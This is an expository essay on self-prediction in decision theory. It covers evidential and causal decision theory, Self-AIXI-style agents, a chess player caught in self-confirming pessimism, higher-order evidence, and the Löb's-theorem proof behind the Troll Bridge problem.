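policy-evidential: P(s | h, a, π)

causal: P(s | h)

There is only one causal version. CDT ignores what acts indicate, so taking the whole future policy into account provides no further evidence.

They separate the two evidential versions with an example in which a parasite makes people fond of cats. An agent that may later meet a kitten can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. A policy-evidential agent notices that it would not pet a kitten if it met one, takes this as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. An action-evidential agent draws no such conclusion until it meets a kitten, so it pays for the test. The policy-evidential agent relies on its plan for a meeting that may never happen, which seems a poor substitute for a medical test.

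EDT and CDT recommend different moves to the chess player if her later blunders count as things that happen to her. On the 2 per cent record, both evidential versions put her chance of winning with the sacrifice at about 0.40, so she plays safe. CDT uses her prior credence of 0.1 that today is a careless day, which puts the chance at 0.875, so she sacrifices. The disagreement disappears if she has already noticed that the sacrifice attracts her and has taken this as evidence about whether today is a careless day. The history h then includes the attraction, and CDT also puts her chance of winning with the sacrifice at about 0.40.

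Her blunders must count as events because these theories do not otherwise allow for mistakes. When the agent evaluates an act, it assumes it will follow its policy later, and that policy must prescribe the act it will then rate most highly. Everitt and colleagues call this requirement time consistency and regard violations of it as bad planning, in which an agent wrongly predicts its own acts. Their agents are therefore sophisticated choosers, who predict what they will later think best and assume they will do it.

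Such an agent may still have to plan around its own later choices. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone, leaving a second box that contains a thousand dollars. An agent that follows CDT takes both, because its choice cannot change what is already in the closed box. Everitt and colleagues add a stage before the prediction, where the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. The CDT agent signs, because the fine will make it take one box. The predictor therefore puts in the million, and the agent ends up with $700,000 instead of $1,000. An agent that follows EDT would take one box anyway and doesn't need the contract.

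### Agents that learn to predict themselves

More recent theoretical work replaces the assumption of correct future choices with predictions learned from experience. Much of it builds on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, which considers every computable environment it might be in and plans the best response. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced a variant called Self-AIXI. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that Self-AIXI predicts its own future behaviour instead of searching through all possible sequences of acts. It gives more weight to policies that have predicted its past acts well. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this to how people plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

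Self-AIXI is in effect an actualist, because it rates an act by what it expects to do afterwards, whether or not it could do better. Other researchers have gone further in having agents predict their own acts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies versions of AIXI that explain their own acts by the same rules as their observations. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that are uncertain about themselves as well as their surroundings and that follow EDT. Such an agent will cooperate with an exact copy of itself, because its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

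An agent that relies on self-prediction and wrongly expects to handle an act badly may avoid the act and never find out that it was wrong. The agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) deals with this by acting at random a small fraction of the time. Otherwise, it predicts the total reward that would follow each act, given how it behaves, and chooses the act with the highest prediction. Kim and Lee prove that, for suitable settings, its performance eventually comes as close as one likes to the best possible. They also use their method to prove a similar result for Self-AIXI, without the strong assumptions in the 2023 proof.

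The proof for Kim and Lee's own agent requires that the agent's initial hypotheses include the true account of its future rewards. This is hard to guarantee, because its rewards depend on its actions, which depend on its predictions, which depend on those hypotheses. Kim and Lee satisfy the condition with a reflective oracle, an idealized device that can answer questions about programs that consult it. Their result concerns only the long run, and it compares the agent with the best it could still do given what has already happened. An agent that blows itself up on a bridge meets that standard afterwards, because nothing it could do from then on would be better.

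## When a prediction of one's own mistakes supports itself

A chess player with a record of her finished games can look up how often she sacrifices her queen on careful days, and her decision about today's sacrifice doesn't change that rate. Suppose instead that she has no record, and that on careful days she calculates her chance of winning and plays the better move. How often she sacrifices when careful then depends on the result of her calculation, which in turn depends on how often she sacrifices when careful.

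The other figures can stay as they were. She is careless on 10 per cent of days and sacrifices half the time on those days. The sacrifice wins 95 per cent of the time when she is careful and 20 per cent when she is careless, and the safe move always wins half the time. If r is her rate of sacrificing on careful days, then

P(win | sacrifice) = (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.9 × r × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × r)

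| Rate r on careful days | Credence that today is careless, given a sacrifice | Chance of winning with the sacrifice | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.91 | Sacrifice |
| about 3.7% | 0.60 | 0.50 | Neither |
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.21 | Safe move |

If she always sacrifices on careful days, a sacrifice suggests that today is a careful day. Sacrificing then has the higher expected utility, so she does it. If she refuses on careful days, apart from a slip one time in a thousand, a sacrifice almost certainly means that today is a careless day. The safe move then has the higher expected utility, so she refuses. In both cases her credences obey the probability axioms and she is right about her own habits, so the axioms don't determine which of the two solutions she follows.

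A rate of about 3.7 per cent is also consistent, because the two moves are then equally good and she has no reason to change. But this solution is unstable. If she thinks her rate is slightly higher, the sacrifice looks better, so she plays it more often, which makes it look better still. If she thinks her rate is slightly lower, the reverse happens, until she almost never sacrifices.

If the player never sacrifices on careful days, the pessimistic solution remains however rare careless days are. If q is the proportion of careless days, the tipping point is r = q / (3(1 − q)). Her r is 0, which is below the tipping point for every q above 0. Even if she is careless on only one day in a million, she is certain that a sacrifice would mean today is a careless day. But if she sacrifices by accident on one careful occasion in a thousand, refusing stops being consistent once fewer than about three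 days in a thousand are careless, because careful sacrifices then make up enough of the total for the move to be worth playing.

Before she knows what kind of day it is, a player who always sacrifices when careful can expect to win 89 per cent of these positions, and a player who refuses can expect to win about 49 per cent. But instead of comparing the two habits at the board, the refusing player asks what a single sacrifice would indicate given the habit she has, and finds that it would probably lose.

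### Coherence and support

The refusing player's credences are coherent. By contrast, Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, describes someone with incoherent credences who suspects himself of being too optimistic about the weather. His credence in sun tomorrow is 0.8, and he is 90 per cent confident that this is his credence. But he thinks that if it is, the probability of sun is only 0.6. The axioms then require his credence in sun to be at least 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, and at most 0.64. He has failed to use the evidence of his own optimism, and his credence of 0.8 is too high to be coherent.

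The chess player has used everything she believes about herself, but a different, equally coherent set of beliefs would have led her to the opposite move.

Having two solutions is also different from circular self-prediction, in which the belief that a move is bad has no support except itself. The refusing player's reasoning is close to circular, but she has some outside reasons. She knows that she has careless days, that she often sacrifices on them and that she usually loses when she does. Only her rate of sacrificing on careful days depends on her verdict.

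A purely circular player would have none of this information. She could still be certain, without violating any axiom, that the sacrifice was bad and that she would blunder after it, because the axioms require her credences to fit together but don't require grounds for them. A player with an excellent record could still be incoherent if she miscalculated her probabilities.

### Leaps that depend on confidence

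William James gave a well-known example of a belief that helps make itself true. In *The Sentiment of Rationality*, reprinted in *The Will to Believe* (1897), a climber in the Alps can escape only by making a dangerous leap. If he trusts himself, his nerve holds and he lands safely, but if he doubts himself, he hesitates until he is exhausted, jumps in despair and falls. James thought the climber would be wise to believe he can make it.

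Suppose the climber's chance of success is 0.9 if his credence in success is at least 0.5, and 0.1 otherwise. A credence of 0.9 is then accurate, and so is a credence of 0.1. If landing is worth 10, falling is worth −10 and staying put is worth 0, the leap has an expected value of 8 for a climber with credence 0.9 and −8 for one with credence 0.1. The first should leap and the second should stay put, although both judge their chances accurately.

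Reaber, in *Rational Feedback*, gives a general treatment of such cases. Suppose the chance that a statement is true depends on an agent's credence c in it, according to a known function f. An agent that knows its own credence also knows the chance, so its credence should match the chance:

c = f(c)

A credence that satisfies this equation is a fixed point of f. If there is only one, the agent should adopt it, but the climber has two. In Leap, a case Hilary Greaves published in 2013, the jumper's chance of success always equals his credence in success, so every credence from 0 to 1 is a fixed point.

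Reaber asks whether anything about rationality could select one fixed point over another. Under the standard Bayesian rule, conditionalization, an agent should respond to new evidence by adopting the credences it already had conditional on that evidence. The agent should therefore end up at whichever fixed point conditionalizing leads to, which is an uninformative answer. If the agent is unsure how it will react to the evidence, it may also need to count that reaction as part of the evidence. The rule would then require as an input the reaction it was meant to determine.

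A more informative rule would favour accuracy. If an agent knows that a statement has a chance of 0.99, a credence of 0.99 will probably be very close to the truth, while a credence of 0.5 in a statement with a chance of 0.5 is never close. An agent that wants accurate credences should therefore prefer the fixed point farthest from one half. Reaber doubts that rationality requires this preference, and the rule doesn't settle Greaves's case, because 0 and 1 are equally far from one half.

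Accuracy is also a poor guide for the chess player. It happens to favour sacrificing on her original figures, because 0.91 is farther from one half than 0.21. But suppose she wins only 2 per cent of her careless sacrifices. The pessimistic solution then gives the sacrifice a chance of about 0.04, which is farther from one half than the optimistic 0.90, so under this rule she would refuse. Yet she would still win about 88 per cent of these positions if she habitually sacrificed on careful days, compared with 48 per cent if she habitually refused.

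Perhaps an agent can simply choose a fixed point. In another of Reaber's examples, the king of Mars makes a captive his adviser and has each prisoner executed with a probability equal to the adviser's credence that the execution will happen. After enough days, the adviser might come to think of herself as deciding who dies. David Velleman's view of belief seems to allow something like this, but his critics insist that a rational belief must respond to evidence. Reaber thinks Velleman is closer to the truth than most philosophers suppose, but he leaves open whether the adviser would be choosing what to believe.

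The chess player's circular reasoning is harder to defend than the doubtful climber's. His doubt makes him jump badly, so he is right that he would fall, but her doubt has no effect on how well she plays. If today is a careful day, the sacrifice would win 95 per cent of the time even if she is the kind of player who refuses to make it. Her habit of refusing changes only how strongly a sacrifice would indicate that today is a careful day.

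### Records that confirm a habit

A record of past games usually counts as an outside reason, but her habits affect what goes into it. Suppose she meets 100,000 positions that allow the sacrifice. In the 10,000 that come up on careless days, she sacrifices 5,000 times and wins 1,000 of those games. If she sacrifices on careful days only when she slips, that adds 90 sacrifices and about 86 wins. Her record then shows that she wins about 21 per cent of the games in which she sacrifices, as she expected.

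If she sacrifices whenever she is careful, her record contains the same careless games plus 90,000 careful ones, of which she wins 85,500. Her overall success rate is then 91 per cent. Both records are accurate, and each supports the habit that produced it. A record collected before today's decision can therefore look like independent evidence when it reflects an old circular judgement.

To detect this, she needs to separate the careful games from the careless ones. The refusing player can see from her 90 accidental sacrifices that she usually wins when careful. If she never sacrificed by accident, she would have no such games, and nothing in her experience would contradict her belief that sacrificing would make her lose.

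In 1993, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined a similar situation in games with several players, called a self-confirming equilibrium. Each player does what is best given her beliefs, and her beliefs are correct about everything she observes. She may still be wrong about what would follow a move that nobody makes, and because nobody makes it, she never finds out. A Nash equilibrium rules out this error, because each player responds to the others' actual strategies, including how they would respond to moves that never occur.

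An agent that always wades might in this way hold a false belief about the bridge forever. However, an untested belief is not necessarily circular. A person who avoids an unfamiliar mushroom because a botanist warned her that it is poisonous never tests that belief, but she has a good outside reason for it.

### What an unexpected move shows

Game theorists have debated what to infer when a player does something a rational player supposedly would not do. Suppose Ann and Bob take turns, and each can stop the game or pass. The table gives their payoffs.

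| How the game ends | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops on her first turn | 1 | 0 |
| Ann passes and Bob stops | 0 | 2 |
| Both pass and Ann stops on her second turn | 3 | 1 |
| Ann passes on her second turn | 2 | 4 |

Backward induction solves the game from the end. Ann would stop on her second turn, because 3 is more than 2. Bob expects this, so he would stop on his turn to get 2 instead of 1. Ann expects that, so she should stop on her first turn.

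Ken Binmore objected in the 1980s to arguments of this kind. Bob gets to choose only if Ann has passed, which a rational Ann would never do according to the argument. Yet the argument depends on Bob still expecting her to choose rationally on her next turn. If he instead takes her pass as a sign of irrationality and thinks the chance that she will pass again is more than one in three, he should pass too. Ann can then stop and collect 3, so passing was a good choice for her if she expected Bob to think her irrational.

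Philip Reny argued that in many such games the players cannot keep a shared belief in one another's rationality at every point, because play reaches some points only if that belief is false. Robert Stalnaker distinguished what Bob believes about Ann from how he would revise his beliefs if she surprised him. Bob can be certain that Ann is rational and still be disposed to read a pass as a single slip or as a sign that she will keep making mistakes, and rationality alone doesn't determine which.

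A chess player who considers a move she would not normally make has to interpret it in the same way. What she can infer from it about her later moves depends on whether her errors have a common cause. The fact that the move is unexpected doesn't show whether they do, so she needs other evidence. Ann's game also shows that the belief that a surprising move is irrational doesn't always confirm itself, because the move can turn out to be a good one when another player acts on that belief.

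### A limit on self-distrust

An agent that knows its own credences can distrust its present judgement only up to a point. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish an unreliable faculty, which doesn't track the truth well, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to get things wrong. They prove limits on how mistaken an agent can reasonably think it is about a subject.

One simple limit takes a few lines to derive. Let X be any statement, and let A be the statement "X is true exactly when my credence in X is below one half". Suppose the agent always knows its credence in X.

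- If its credence in X is below one half, it is certain of this. A is then true, by the agent's lights, exactly when X is true. Its credence in A therefore equals its credence in X, which is below one half.
- If its credence in X is one half or more, it is certain of this too. A is then true exactly when X is false. Its credence in A equals 1 minus its credence in X, which is at most one half.

Either way, the agent cannot coherently give A a credence above one half. It can reach that limit if its credence in X is exactly one half. The limit rises gradually as the agent's self-knowledge gets worse. For example, if the agent gives 5 per cent credence to being wrong about which side of one half its credence falls on, it can give A a credence of up to 0.55.

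Weaker self-criticism can be incoherent too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* considers an agent that has a credence above 0.99 in some statement but is also more than 5 per cent confident that it has made a serious error about it. A serious error here means being nearly certain of the statement when it is false, or of its negation when it is true. If the agent knows that its credence is above 0.99, it can be in error only if the statement is false. It must then give the negation a credence above 0.05, but its credence in the statement leaves less than 0.01 for the negation.

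The usual advice to an agent with this kind of evidence is to change the credence it doubts. In Egan and Elga's example, which Christensen retells, a geologist studies Professor Z's record and concludes that Z's opinions about geology are highly inaccurate. She then discovers that she is Professor Z. She should revise her opinions about geology, and she may then no longer be the anti-expert described in the record.

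The encyclopedia objects to this. If she thinks only her past self was unreliable, it is unclear why she should change her current beliefs. If she thinks her present self is unreliable, she has the incoherent credences she was trying to avoid. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, goes further, arguing that real people are sometimes more rational for believing they are anti-experts.

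Christensen questions the assumption that a rational agent is certain of its own credences. Suppose reputable psychologists tell him that most people have a tiny hidden credence, perhaps 0.0001, that they are the Messiah. He thinks he may have it too, but that even if he does, the chance that he is the Messiah is less than one in a million, because millions of people with that credence are not. He therefore thinks that this credence, if he has it, is far too high, and he seems right to think so. Christensen still accepts the main idea behind Egan and Elga's result. The more accurately an agent knows its credences, the less it can disapprove of them without being incoherent.

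Some cases seem to leave the agent with no acceptable credence. In *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma*, Raleigh discusses Earl Conee's example of a device that makes a person believe their brain is in a certain state exactly when it is not. Raleigh compares this to a well-known problem in which a man can go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, who predicts reliably, has predicted which city he will be in and will meet him there. Whichever city the man chooses, his choice is evidence that the other would have been better.

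Conee recommends that the wearer of the device suspend judgement. Roy Sorensen replies that she could then easily infer what state her brain is in. He thinks she should refuse to believe that the device works on her, however strong the evidence. Raleigh argues that this refusal will not always help, because a person can create a similar problem without a device by considering the thought "I am not in this total current mental state". Unlike the chess player's case, which has two stable answers, these cases seem to have none.

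### Distrust of a future self

The limit on self-distrust doesn't apply to an agent's future credences. The derivation worked because A was about the same credence the agent was using to assess X. Suppose A is instead the claim that X is true exactly when the agent's credence in X tomorrow is below one half. The agent can be certain that it will give X a credence of 0.99 tomorrow, but give X almost no credence today. It should then be almost certain of A.

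Christensen's example is a drug that makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she will take the drug tomorrow shouldn't raise her credence today that she can fly. This is a counterexample to Bas van Fraassen's principle of Reflection, which says that an agent should defer to its future credences. If P₀ is the agent's credence now and P₁ its credence later, the principle is

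P₀(X | P₁(X) = r) = r

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, proves a qualified version. An agent that knows its present credences should satisfy Reflection if it is certain that it will conditionalize and that the evidence it learns will be true. When it expects to fall short of this, it should correct for the error it expects:

P₀(X | P₁(X) = r) = r − D

Here D is the amount by which the agent expects its later credence to be too high. In one of Briggs's examples, a magician called Persi claims to know how a fair coin landed. There is a 90 per cent chance that he knows, and otherwise he is guessing. He is so persuasive that his listener will become certain of whatever he reports. If he says heads, the probability that the coin landed heads is 95 per cent, because even a guess is right half the time. The listener should therefore subtract 0.05 from her future credence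 of 1.

A chess player can make the same correction. Suppose she expects to feel 90 per cent sure of winning after the sacrifice, but in the past she has won only 60 per cent of the positions she felt that sure about. Then D is 0.3, and her current credence that she will win, given that she later feels 90 per cent sure, should be 0.6.

Van Fraassen supported Reflection with a betting argument. If an agent violates the principle, a bookmaker who knows its credences can offer it a series of bets that each seem fair when offered but together guarantee a loss. Briggs replies that such a loss is not always a sign of incoherence. An incoherent agent would lose on the bets in every possible situation. An agent that violates Reflection would win on some of them if its later credences were different, but then it would have accepted different bets. Its losses are a sign of self-doubt, which Briggs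 defines as the belief or suspicion that one's beliefs are incoherent. Someone who expects to take the drug is right to have this suspicion.

So a player can be coherent while expecting to play badly later, but her coherence doesn't show that she has a good reason to expect it. Briggs notes that the corrected formula is just a consequence of the probability axioms, and it gives the right answer only if D is right. The formula applies equally whether she got D from a hundred old games or from her assumption that the sacrifice is a bad move.

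### Judging reliability independently

The missing piece seems to be a rule about where evidence of unreliability may come from. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, points out that an updated weather forecast can require people to change their credence in sun without suggesting that they were irrational before. Other evidence does suggest a failure of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the example of Aisha, a pilot who concludes from her instruments that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning without their noticing. At that altitude, pilots get such calculations right only half the time.

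Aisha's only evidence that her conclusion is right is the calculation in doubt, so it would be dogmatic of her to argue that she must be immune because she reached the right conclusion. Christensen and others hold that she should set that calculation aside when she judges how reliable she is, a requirement epistemologists often call Independence.

The principle, which was meant to block unearned confidence, also counts against unearned pessimism. If the chess player sets aside her verdict on the sacrifice, she can't use a rate of careful sacrifices that depends on it. This rules out both the pessimistic rate of 0.1 per cent and the optimistic rate of 100 per cent. She still knows that 10 per cent of her days are careless. If she has no independent information about what a sacrifice would indicate about whether she is being careful, she might use that figure unchanged. Her chance of winning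 would then be 0.875, so she should sacrifice.

She could instead admit that she doesn't know which habit she has. If she gives equal credence to always sacrificing when careful and to sacrificing only by accident, her chance of winning given a sacrifice is again about 0.875, because a sacrifice is strong evidence that she has the first habit. Players with the second rarely make one. Refusing is the better choice only if she is more than 96 per cent sure, before counting the sacrifice as evidence, that she has the second habit. The pessimistic solution therefore requires her to be nearly certain about her own habits, as well as to doubt her play.

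There are serious objections to Independence, though these calculations make it look attractive. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that setting evidence aside can require an agent to break a rule of rationality. Suppose Aisha's instrument readings logically entail that she has enough fuel. Adding a fact about her altitude doesn't change that. If she ought to believe what her evidence entails, she ought to believe that she has enough fuel, even though Independence requires her not to rely on the calculation. Any rule that settled this conflict could come into doubt, and the same problem would arise again.

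Sophie Horowitz and Miriam Schoenfield point out a different problem. An agent that reasons perfectly would be more accurate if it ignored all evidence of its own unreliability, because that evidence can only lead it away from correct conclusions. But few agents can know that they reason perfectly. Aisha, for example, has to decide whether to fly on without knowing whether she is one of the pilots who got the answer right.

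Some philosophers say she may believe that she has enough fuel while also believing that her evidence probably doesn't support this. Horowitz replies that she could then check many of her calculations against her own conclusions, find that they always agreed, and decide that the altitude never affects her. This reasoning would be as circular as the pessimist's, and more dangerous when flying.

Independence is hardest to apply when an agent doubts its whole way of reasoning, because it has nothing left with which to judge how reliable that reasoning is. Aisha, by contrast, can set aside one calculation and still think about altitude and oxygen, and the chess player can set aside her verdict on one move and still use her knowledge of probability.

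### Whether some circles are acceptable

Adam Elga, drawing on earlier work by David Lewis and Hartry Field, argues that an agent's most basic methods of forming beliefs must recommend themselves. A method that recommended a different one would give inconsistent instructions. On this view, an agent may trust its basic methods even though it can't check them without using them. Christensen disagrees about one consequence, because he thinks an agent might have to keep following a correct rule even when it has good reason to doubt that the rule is correct.

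Demski's 2024 LessWrong post *Circular Reasoning* defends such reasoning in a limited way. He points out that an argument from a claim to itself is logically valid, although it usually should not convince anyone. Likewise, each of the chess player's two arguments is valid given the habit it starts from, but should not persuade a player with the other habit.

Elga's view permits an agent to start by trusting its basic methods, but it doesn't support the pessimistic player, because her rule about sacrifices is not a basic method. She can examine it using arithmetic and her knowledge of other games, and if she does, she finds a rival habit that is just as consistent and wins far more often. It wouldn't help her to say that she already believes the sacrifice is bad. Some philosophers hold that merely having a belief is a reason to keep it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes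 to Epistemic Self-Doubt* calls epistemic conservatism. But this would give the optimist an equally good reason to keep sacrificing.

The chess player can therefore give up her pessimism without becoming incoherent. An agent that must accept whatever its logic proves may be unable to do so, because Löb's theorem can single out the pessimistic answer.

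## How a proof-seeking agent concludes that the bridge will blow up

The chess player could have given up her pessimistic view of the sacrifice, but the agent in the original version of Troll Bridge acts only on what it can prove in PA and must accept whatever PA proves about it. PA proves that the bridge will blow up if the agent crosses. The proof relies on PA's ability to express statements about its own proofs.

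### Peano arithmetic and Löb's theorem

The axioms of PA describe zero, counting up by one, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. All its statements are about natural numbers. But programs and proofs are finite strings of symbols, and a number can encode any such string, so PA can also express statements such as "this program outputs 'cross'" and "PA proves X". Let □X stand for "PA proves X". The arguments below use these facts:

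- If PA proves X, it also proves □X, because checking a proof is a matter of simple arithmetic.
- PA proves that if □X and □(X → Y), then □Y.
- PA proves that if □X, then □□X.

If PA is inconsistent, it proves every statement, including 0 = 1. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

A person can say of any claim, "If I have a valid proof of this, it is true", without committing herself to the claim. In 1955, the logician Martin Löb showed that PA has no such freedom:

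*If PA proves □X → X, then PA proves X.*

PA can therefore prove □X → X, the statement that X is true if PA proves it, only if PA can prove X. When X is "0 = 1", □X → X is equivalent to the consistency of PA, and the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. For this reason, nLab's *Löb's theorem*, an entry in an online mathematics encyclopedia, calls it a generalization of Gödel's result.

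Löb's theorem has a short proof. Suppose PA proves □X → X, and form a larger theory by adding "not X" to PA as an axiom. The larger theory proves that PA does not prove X, because it contains "not X" and proves □X → X. If PA does not prove X, then adding "not X" to PA causes no contradiction, because deriving a contradiction from "not X" would prove X. The larger theory can reproduce this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it is therefore inconsistent. This means that "not X" contradicts PA, so PA proves X.

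A commenter on *Troll Bridge* suggested a case that makes Löb's theorem easier to picture. Suppose a bridge is safe exactly if PA proves that it is safe. PA can prove "if PA proves the bridge safe, it is safe", because that is how the bridge works. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the bridge is safe, so it is. This rules out the case where PA doesn't prove the bridge safe and it isn't. Both cases seem possible at first, like the chess player's two consistent habits.

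Löb's theorem resembles Haskell Curry's paradox about the sentence "If this sentence is true, then X". Ordinary reasoning about that sentence seems to prove X, whatever X is. A letter to the editors of Inference points out that people accept Löb's result and reject Curry's, although the derivations are almost identical, and argues that both should fail. However, Curry's argument cannot be stated in PA, because PA can express "PA proves this sentence" but not "this sentence is true".

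### Spurious proofs and the chicken rule

A proof-seeking agent has its own source code and a description of its surroundings. It looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I do this, I get that much". *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, shows how such an agent can fail at a trivial choice called the five-and-ten problem. The agent wants as much money as possible and may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

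Surprisingly, the search succeeds. Let X be the statement "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". Suppose PA proves X. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5, which makes the first half of X true. The second half is also true, because in logic "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10. So if PA proves X, then X is true. PA can prove this, so by Löb's theorem PA proves X, and the agent takes the $5.

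*Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because it can prove that taking it leads to nothing, and that statement is true only because the agent rejects the $10. A longer search doesn't help, since it is more likely to find the spurious proof. Comparing the bills using the shortest proofs the agent can find works in the simplest case, where a legitimate proof that the $10 is worth $10 takes a few lines. But if a more complicated program pays out the same amounts, the legitimate proof gets longer while the spurious one barely changes.

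A spurious proof has a weakness that a designer can exploit. The set-up itself implies that taking the $10 yields $10. If PA also proves that taking it yields $0, then PA proves that the agent does not take the $10. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* therefore gives its agent an instruction to "play chicken with the universe" before it does anything else. If the agent's logic proves that it will not perform some act, it performs that act at once. Only afterwards does it look for proofs about what each act leads to. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a family of theories that choose among whole policies. The halting oracle is an imaginary device that tells the agent whether a proof exists.)

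With this chicken rule in place, suppose PA proved that the agent would not take the $10. The agent would then take it, and PA would have proved something false. As long as everything PA proves is true, no such proof exists, so there is no spurious proof against the $10 either, and the agent never has to act on the rule.

Some agents follow a version of the rule without a separate instruction. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and performs the first act that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. Suppose PA proved that this agent would not perform some act. PA would then also prove that the act leads to the best outcome, because a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. The agent would find this proof while considering the best outcome and perform the act, unless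 it had already found another act that provably leads to that outcome. Eisenstat's agent and the agent at the bridge both have an implicit chicken rule of this kind.

### Eisenstat's counterexample

Eisenstat was responding to a conjecture that Scott Garrabrant put forward at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organization in Berkeley. It concerned what would happen if an agent did something it will not in fact do. Provability alone is a poor guide to this, because if PA can prove that the agent won't take the $10, it can also prove that taking it leads to $10, to $0 or to anything else. Garrabrant conjectured that if "A implies B" has a much shorter proof than "A implies not B", then B would happen if A were true.

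In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, action 2 is worth 5, while action 1 is worth 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10". Otherwise it takes action 2. Eisenstat shows that PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0". His proof follows the same pattern as the short proof of Löb's theorem. Add to PA the supposition that the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. The larger theory can then reason as follows:

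1. PA is consistent, because otherwise action 1 would have yielded 0.
2. The agent took action 1, so its search succeeded, and PA proves that action 1 yields 10.
3. PA can prove that the search succeeds, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10.
4. Since PA is consistent and proves this, it cannot refute the supposition that the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. Adding that supposition to PA therefore causes no contradiction.

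The larger theory has now proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes the supposition and so proves that action 1 leads to 0. It does not prove the opposite, because it cannot rule out that it is inconsistent, and if it were, the agent would take action 1 and get 0.

Only one of the two rival statements has a proof, so according to the conjecture the agent would get 0 if it took action 1. By the same reasoning, PA would be inconsistent if the agent took action 1. Eisenstat finds both claims intuitively wrong, because PA is consistent and its consistency shouldn't depend on what the agent does.

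Comparing a proof with no proof at all may not be a fair test of a conjecture about length, so Eisenstat adds a version in which the agent considers only proofs up to some length n. One can prove that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10, by running the agent's program and seeing that it takes action 2, which makes the conditional true. But any such proof must be longer than n, or the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The length of the proof that action 1 leads to 0 grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n, so for large n this counterintuitive statement has by far the shorter proof.

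Eisenstat says the problem is in the second step of the argument, which infers from the agent's act that its search succeeded. The search causes the act, so this step reasons from effect to cause. The inference is logically valid, but people don't usually work out an act's consequences this way. In a causal diagram, they would cut the links between the act and its usual causes, then trace only its effects. Eisenstat says that nobody has a good equivalent of this operation for logical facts.

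*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to save the conjecture by measuring the length of proofs from PA plus the assumptions that PA is consistent and that the agent takes action 1. These assumptions almost immediately imply that the agent gets 10, whereas a proof that it gets 0 has to use Gödel's theorem. An update to the post reports that Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too.

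### The proof at the bridge

Demski's troll blows up the bridge if this agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, and the payoffs are +10, 0 and −10 as before. A reader of *Troll Bridge* transcribed the agent's program, which follows these instructions in order and stops at the first one that applies:

1. If PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets +10", cross.
2. If PA proves "if the agent wades, it gets +10", wade.
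3. If PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 0", cross.
4. If PA proves "if the agent wades, it gets 0", wade.
5. Otherwise, wade.

Let D, for disaster, be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". We want to show in PA that if PA proves D, then D is true. So suppose that PA proves D and that the agent crosses.

- The program makes the agent cross only if PA proves that crossing yields +10 or that crossing yields 0.
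- Neither amount is −10. Together with D, either proof therefore gives a proof that the agent does not cross.
- If PA proves that the agent does not cross, it also proves "if the agent crosses, it gets +10", since the "if" part is false.
- This is the first proof the agent looks for, and finding it makes the agent cross. PA can prove that this proof exists and that the program responds to it by crossing. So PA proves that the agent crosses.
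- PA now proves both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, so PA is inconsistent.
- The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

If PA proves D, then crossing leads to −10, which is the statement D. PA has therefore proved □D → D, so by Löb's theorem it proves D.

Demski's post infers the inconsistency of PA directly from the agent's conflicting proofs, on the ground that +10 and 0 both differ from −10. But the proofs conflict only if the agent crosses, so by themselves they show only that it doesn't cross. To get a contradiction, PA must also prove that the agent does cross. A commenter asked about this gap and then filled it with the steps given here. Those steps depend on the hidden chicken rule, which tells the agent to cross if there is a proof that it won't.

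If PA proved either that crossing yields +10 or that it yields 0, that proof and D would lead to a contradiction in PA by the same steps. So if PA is consistent, it proves neither. PA does prove from the troll's program that wading yields 0, so the agent wades.

### Löb's theorem inside an assumption

The original write-up makes the two suppositions in the opposite order. It first supposes that the agent crosses, and then that PA proves D. It derives □D → D and applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. Stuart Armstrong objected in the comments that this is not a valid use of the theorem. Löb's theorem requires PA to prove □D → D without any extra assumptions.

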